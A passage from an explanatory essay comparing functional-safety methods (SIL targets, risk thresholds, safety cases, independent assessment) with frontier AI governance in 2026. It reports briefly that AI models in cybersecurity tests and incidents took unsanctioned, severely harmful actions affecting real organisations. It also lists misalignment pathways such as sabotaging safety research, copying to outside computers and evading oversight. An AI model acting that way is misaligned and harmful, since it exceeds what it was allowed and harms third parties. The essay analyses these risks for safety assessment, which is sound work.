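| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After only three more turns of its own activity, the model was less than half as likely to obey. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. A tester should therefore count a whole run as one trial, just as one trial for the robot cell was a person's entry rather than a single camera picture. Even whole runs may not be independent, since all four runs in the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 used the same exercise and attacked the same real company, whose name matched the fictional target's.

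Testing takes longer when failures are counted per run. Rejecting a failure probability of 0.01 per run takes 299 runs without a failure. If those runs are as long as the ones in the incidents, they add up to 3,000 to 10,000 hours of activity. A developer can do them in parallel, but a person or an automated system has to check thousands of actions in each run.

The count then starts again with the next version. In Anthropic's recreated test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A rate measured on Mythos 5 would therefore have overstated the rate for Mythos 5.1 by a factor of more than two. The four OpenAI models that Williams and colleagues studied were released between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, a failure probability measured over several months of use would usually describe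 a model that the developer had already replaced.

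## Safety cases, risk thresholds and outside review for frontier models

Developers of frontier models have to decide whether to release a model before they can measure its failure rate in use, so they rely on other evidence. They test what the model can do, add safeguards if it can do something dangerous, and increasingly write down why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. These steps resemble those of functional safety, but developers rarely quantify the risk.

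| Step | A tank's shutdown | A frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | The tank bursts | Broad classes of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Decide the tolerable risk | 0.0005 bursts a year | Words such as "low" or "sufficiently minimized" |
| Set a target | A PFD of at most 0.005, in the SIL 2 band | A capability level that triggers safeguards |
| Collect evidence | Failure rates and records of disciplined development | Capability tests, alignment tests, monitoring and written arguments |
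| Get an independent assessment | An assessor checks the work against a standard | Outside reviewers work on terms agreed with the developer |

### Capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

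In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A capability level such as Critical means that a model needs more protection, whereas SIL 4 means that a protective function is extremely dependable. The capability level therefore belongs to the hazard analysis, like the discovery that a pump is strong enough to burst the tank. The next step would be to set a target for the safeguards, such as the largest share of dangerous requests they may let through, which the phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not do.

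Anthropic's 2023 policy also tied specific capabilities to specific safety measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies setting such capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely the harm was. A threshold can then be too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the capability cannot access the model. Thresholds for different dangers can also be inconsistent. For example, a company might unknowingly accept 100 times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

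### The case for and against a numerical limit

Koessler and colleagues discuss a more direct alternative, the risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might say that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Regulators in other industries have long used such limits:

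- In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.
- In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.
- For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, depending on the industry and country.

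The range in the last example, a factor of 100,000, suggests that AI regulators could not simply copy a figure from another field.

A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so it does not restrict a capability that turns out to be harmless. It also lets a company compare different dangers using the same unit. A company that sets the threshold in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, it remains usable when better ones appear.

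The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack. For a biological weapon, one expert might estimate how much the model helps someone acquire the organism, and another how much it helps them release it.

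People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh deaths against scientific progress. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability levels, then relying mainly on those levels until risk estimates improve.

This is sensible as long as the estimates are poor, but outsiders can check a capability level only if the company publishes the risk threshold and the calculation that links the two. For the tank, anyone can divide 0.0005 by 0.1 and challenge either number.

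### Risk models built on estimates

The link between a capability and a harm is a risk model, which breaks the path from one to the other into steps that experts can estimate. Here is a small invented model of cybercrime:

200 groups × 5 attacks a year × 0.001 more successes per attack × $10 million per success = $10 million a year.

Only the third input depends directly on the AI model. It is the amount by which the model raises the chance of success, set at a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 2 to 2.1 per cent.

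Suppose that each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about

3^√4 = 9,

giving a range from $1.1 million to $90 million. If the experts are too optimistic about everything, the factor is 3⁴ = 81, and the damage could reach $810 million. With a limit of $50 million a year, the central estimate would pass comfortably, but nobody could be confident that the model met the limit. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 81, nearly the width of two SIL bands.

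The result also depends on what the experts compare the model with. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company assumes its competitors will release similar models anyway, each can conclude that its own release adds little risk, and all of them may behave recklessly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a real risk model of this general form, but with words instead of numbers. The part on misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, covers eight ways a misaligned model with extensive access could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic breaks the risk into factors and rates each one separately.

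| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Expected harm | Whether people or safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Included in the expected harm | Low | Likely |

Readers can turn these words into very different numbers. In the second row, someone who takes "very unlikely" as 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" as 60 per cent gets a 2 per cent chance that such misalignment exists and nobody contains it. Someone who takes them as 0.1 and 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent, which is 200 times lower. The breakdown still helps a critic identify which factor seems too optimistic, but the result is too imprecise to compare with a tolerable rate. It also depends on the claim that the eight pathways are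 sufficient, and they may be incomplete, as a list of triggering conditions for a car may be.

### How much confidence a safety case earns

A safety case for a frontier model usually argues that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument of the first kind about cyberattacks. The argument's main claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

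They distinguish the risk stated in a claim from the confidence that the claim is true. A forecaster who predicts sunny days may be right 19 times out of 20, and that 95 per cent describes the forecaster's reliability, not the weather. A developer can choose between a strong claim it can barely support and a weaker one it can support well.

Barrett and colleagues examined how confidence combines in a small part of the case, the claim that if somebody uses the model for a new type of attack, people will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three others, each with its own evidence, and on four assumptions that the steps of the argument are sound. For illustration, they put confidence in the three supporting claims at 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Multiplying these by the values for the four assumptions gave an overall confidence of 20 per cent.

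They also used a more cautious method that adds up the doubts, counting 60 per cent confidence as 40 per cent doubt. The doubts came to more than 100 per cent, so this method gave no confidence.

They then asked what the parts would need for an overall confidence of 95 per cent. If all seven have the same confidence p,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to about 5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to reach 99.3 per cent confidence in any of the claims. A complete case is much longer, and if it had 70 such parts instead of seven, each would need about 99.93 per cent confidence.

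The requirement is less strict if the doubts overlap. If all seven parts depend on the same uncertain assumption about attackers, they will probably be right or wrong together, and 95 per cent confidence in each could be almost enough. A developer can also support one claim with two arguments. If each justifies 78 per cent confidence and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.22², or about 95 per cent. But as with redundant networks, somebody has to show that the two arguments do not share a mistake.

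Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to simulate the experts who estimate these probabilities. Other people can repeat this procedure and read the reasoning, which is an advantage over a private meeting of specialists. But Kim and colleagues measured high agreement among language models on wrong answers, which suggests that a consensus among them is weak evidence.

A confidence of 95 per cent would also be modest for a catastrophic harm. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. If the claim is wrong, the safety case sets no limit on that chance. A cautious analyst would add the remaining 5 per cent to the risk, as Braband and Schäbe did with their doubts about the threshold, and 5 per cent is 500 times the stated risk.

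Attacks that nobody has foreseen are another difficulty. The safety case relies on monitoring the model after release to deal with them. If the monitoring is in doubt, the developer has to assess the resulting risk, which requires estimating how often unforeseen attacks will happen and how bad they will be. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from an attack.

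They still recommend assessing confidence, because doing so reveals which doubts matter most. They also want people from outside the company to look for flaws. ISO 26262 specifies how much assurance carmakers need for a given risk, but frontier developers have no equivalent standard.

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as the aspiration for these documents, but acknowledged that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

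By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review at each change of stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the company confines a model to an isolated environment. When staff start to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Public release requires protection against misuse as well. As in ISO/PAS 8800, the assurance argument develops alongside the product.

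One safeguard is a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a figure that an assessor could test. It is like a robot's stopping time, which engineers need to know to place a light curtain. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. If nobody notices the problem for two days, a faster stop makes little difference, so a safety case also needs evidence about detection.

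### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than any safety gained from training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

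In the tank analogy, METR agreed that a burst was unlikely because the pump was too weak, not because the shutdown was dependable. That is a legitimate reason to accept a risk, and engineers often prefer a weak pump to a strong one with a shutdown. But it isn't evidence that the shutdown is dependable, and it no longer holds if someone installs a stronger pump. The August report covered models up to 15 July 2026, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since.

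The review was also less independent than an assessment against a standard would normally be. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they did not examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

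METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But in the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe where they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check most of its reasons.

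In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Well-informed people can evidently disagree about when a company has crossed such a threshold, even when they agree about the risk.

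### Assessing one application at a time

Khlaaf argues that whether a general-purpose model is safe is too broad a question to answer. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, within an operational design domain like an automated car's.

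Under this proposal, assessors describe the domain in five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard can arise, the personal characteristics that could expose someone to unfair harm, and the assets at stake. They work through the combinations and record each hazard with its severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer detector was trained on too few pictures of darker skin and may miss tumours in patients with darker skin. Khlaaf's template lists the severity of this hazard as critical and its likelihood as probable.

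Khlaaf's method makes the question of a SIL much clearer by showing what to count, but it leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future research. Suppose that a chemical plant uses a frontier model to read maintenance notes and prevent a pump from restarting while somebody is working on it. The dangerous failure is a restart with a person at the pump, and a demand is any attempt to restart it during such work. Engineers could collect notes from the plant and count how often the model allows a restart that it should have blocked. The resulting figure would apply only to this use at this plant.

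Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. A model that does exactly what its developers intended can still cause harm, so evidence of alignment cannot replace a hazard analysis. The model at the plant may misread a smudged date without being misaligned.

Some hazards are not specific to one application. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can use a general chatbot, whatever uses its developer intended. Models have also acted outside the scope of their tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

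Khlaaf could answer that cybersecurity testing is an application, and that its hazard analysis should have included outside systems. This is a fair point about the institute's tests, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. It is less convincing for the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A misconfiguration had connected those models to the internet, and a stated domain protects people only if something keeps the model inside it.

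The two approaches can work together. The plant would assess errors in reading its notes, and the model's developer would assess misuse and unsanctioned actions across all uses. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest that thresholds for developers make most sense where one event could cause large-scale harm and no intermediate company could be held responsible. Only the plant's part resembles a SIL assessment, because the developer has no single kind of demand to count.

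### What the law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The measures must account for the severity and probability of the risks, but the Act sets no maximum probability. It also does not require independent certification of these models, although EU product law requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning.

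Developers can show compliance with the Act by following its code of practice, under which they define their own tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities and, in many cases, arrange independent outside evaluation. These tiers are levels, but they do not set a limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet the EU rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that OpenAI uses only internally and that might evade oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the document applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, so a regulator who reads it will find mostly capability levels that the company defined itself.

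The United States has no federal law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
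- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models.

As Transformer describes them, the bills rely on evaluations and government powers rather than a permitted failure rate. Approval under the MONITOR Act would come closest to an independent certificate, but a government regulator would issue it rather than a private body such as TÜV. OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements based on capabilities and has backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. These auditors could check whether a company followed its own framework, but to certify a SIL they would also need a defined safety function and a target for it.
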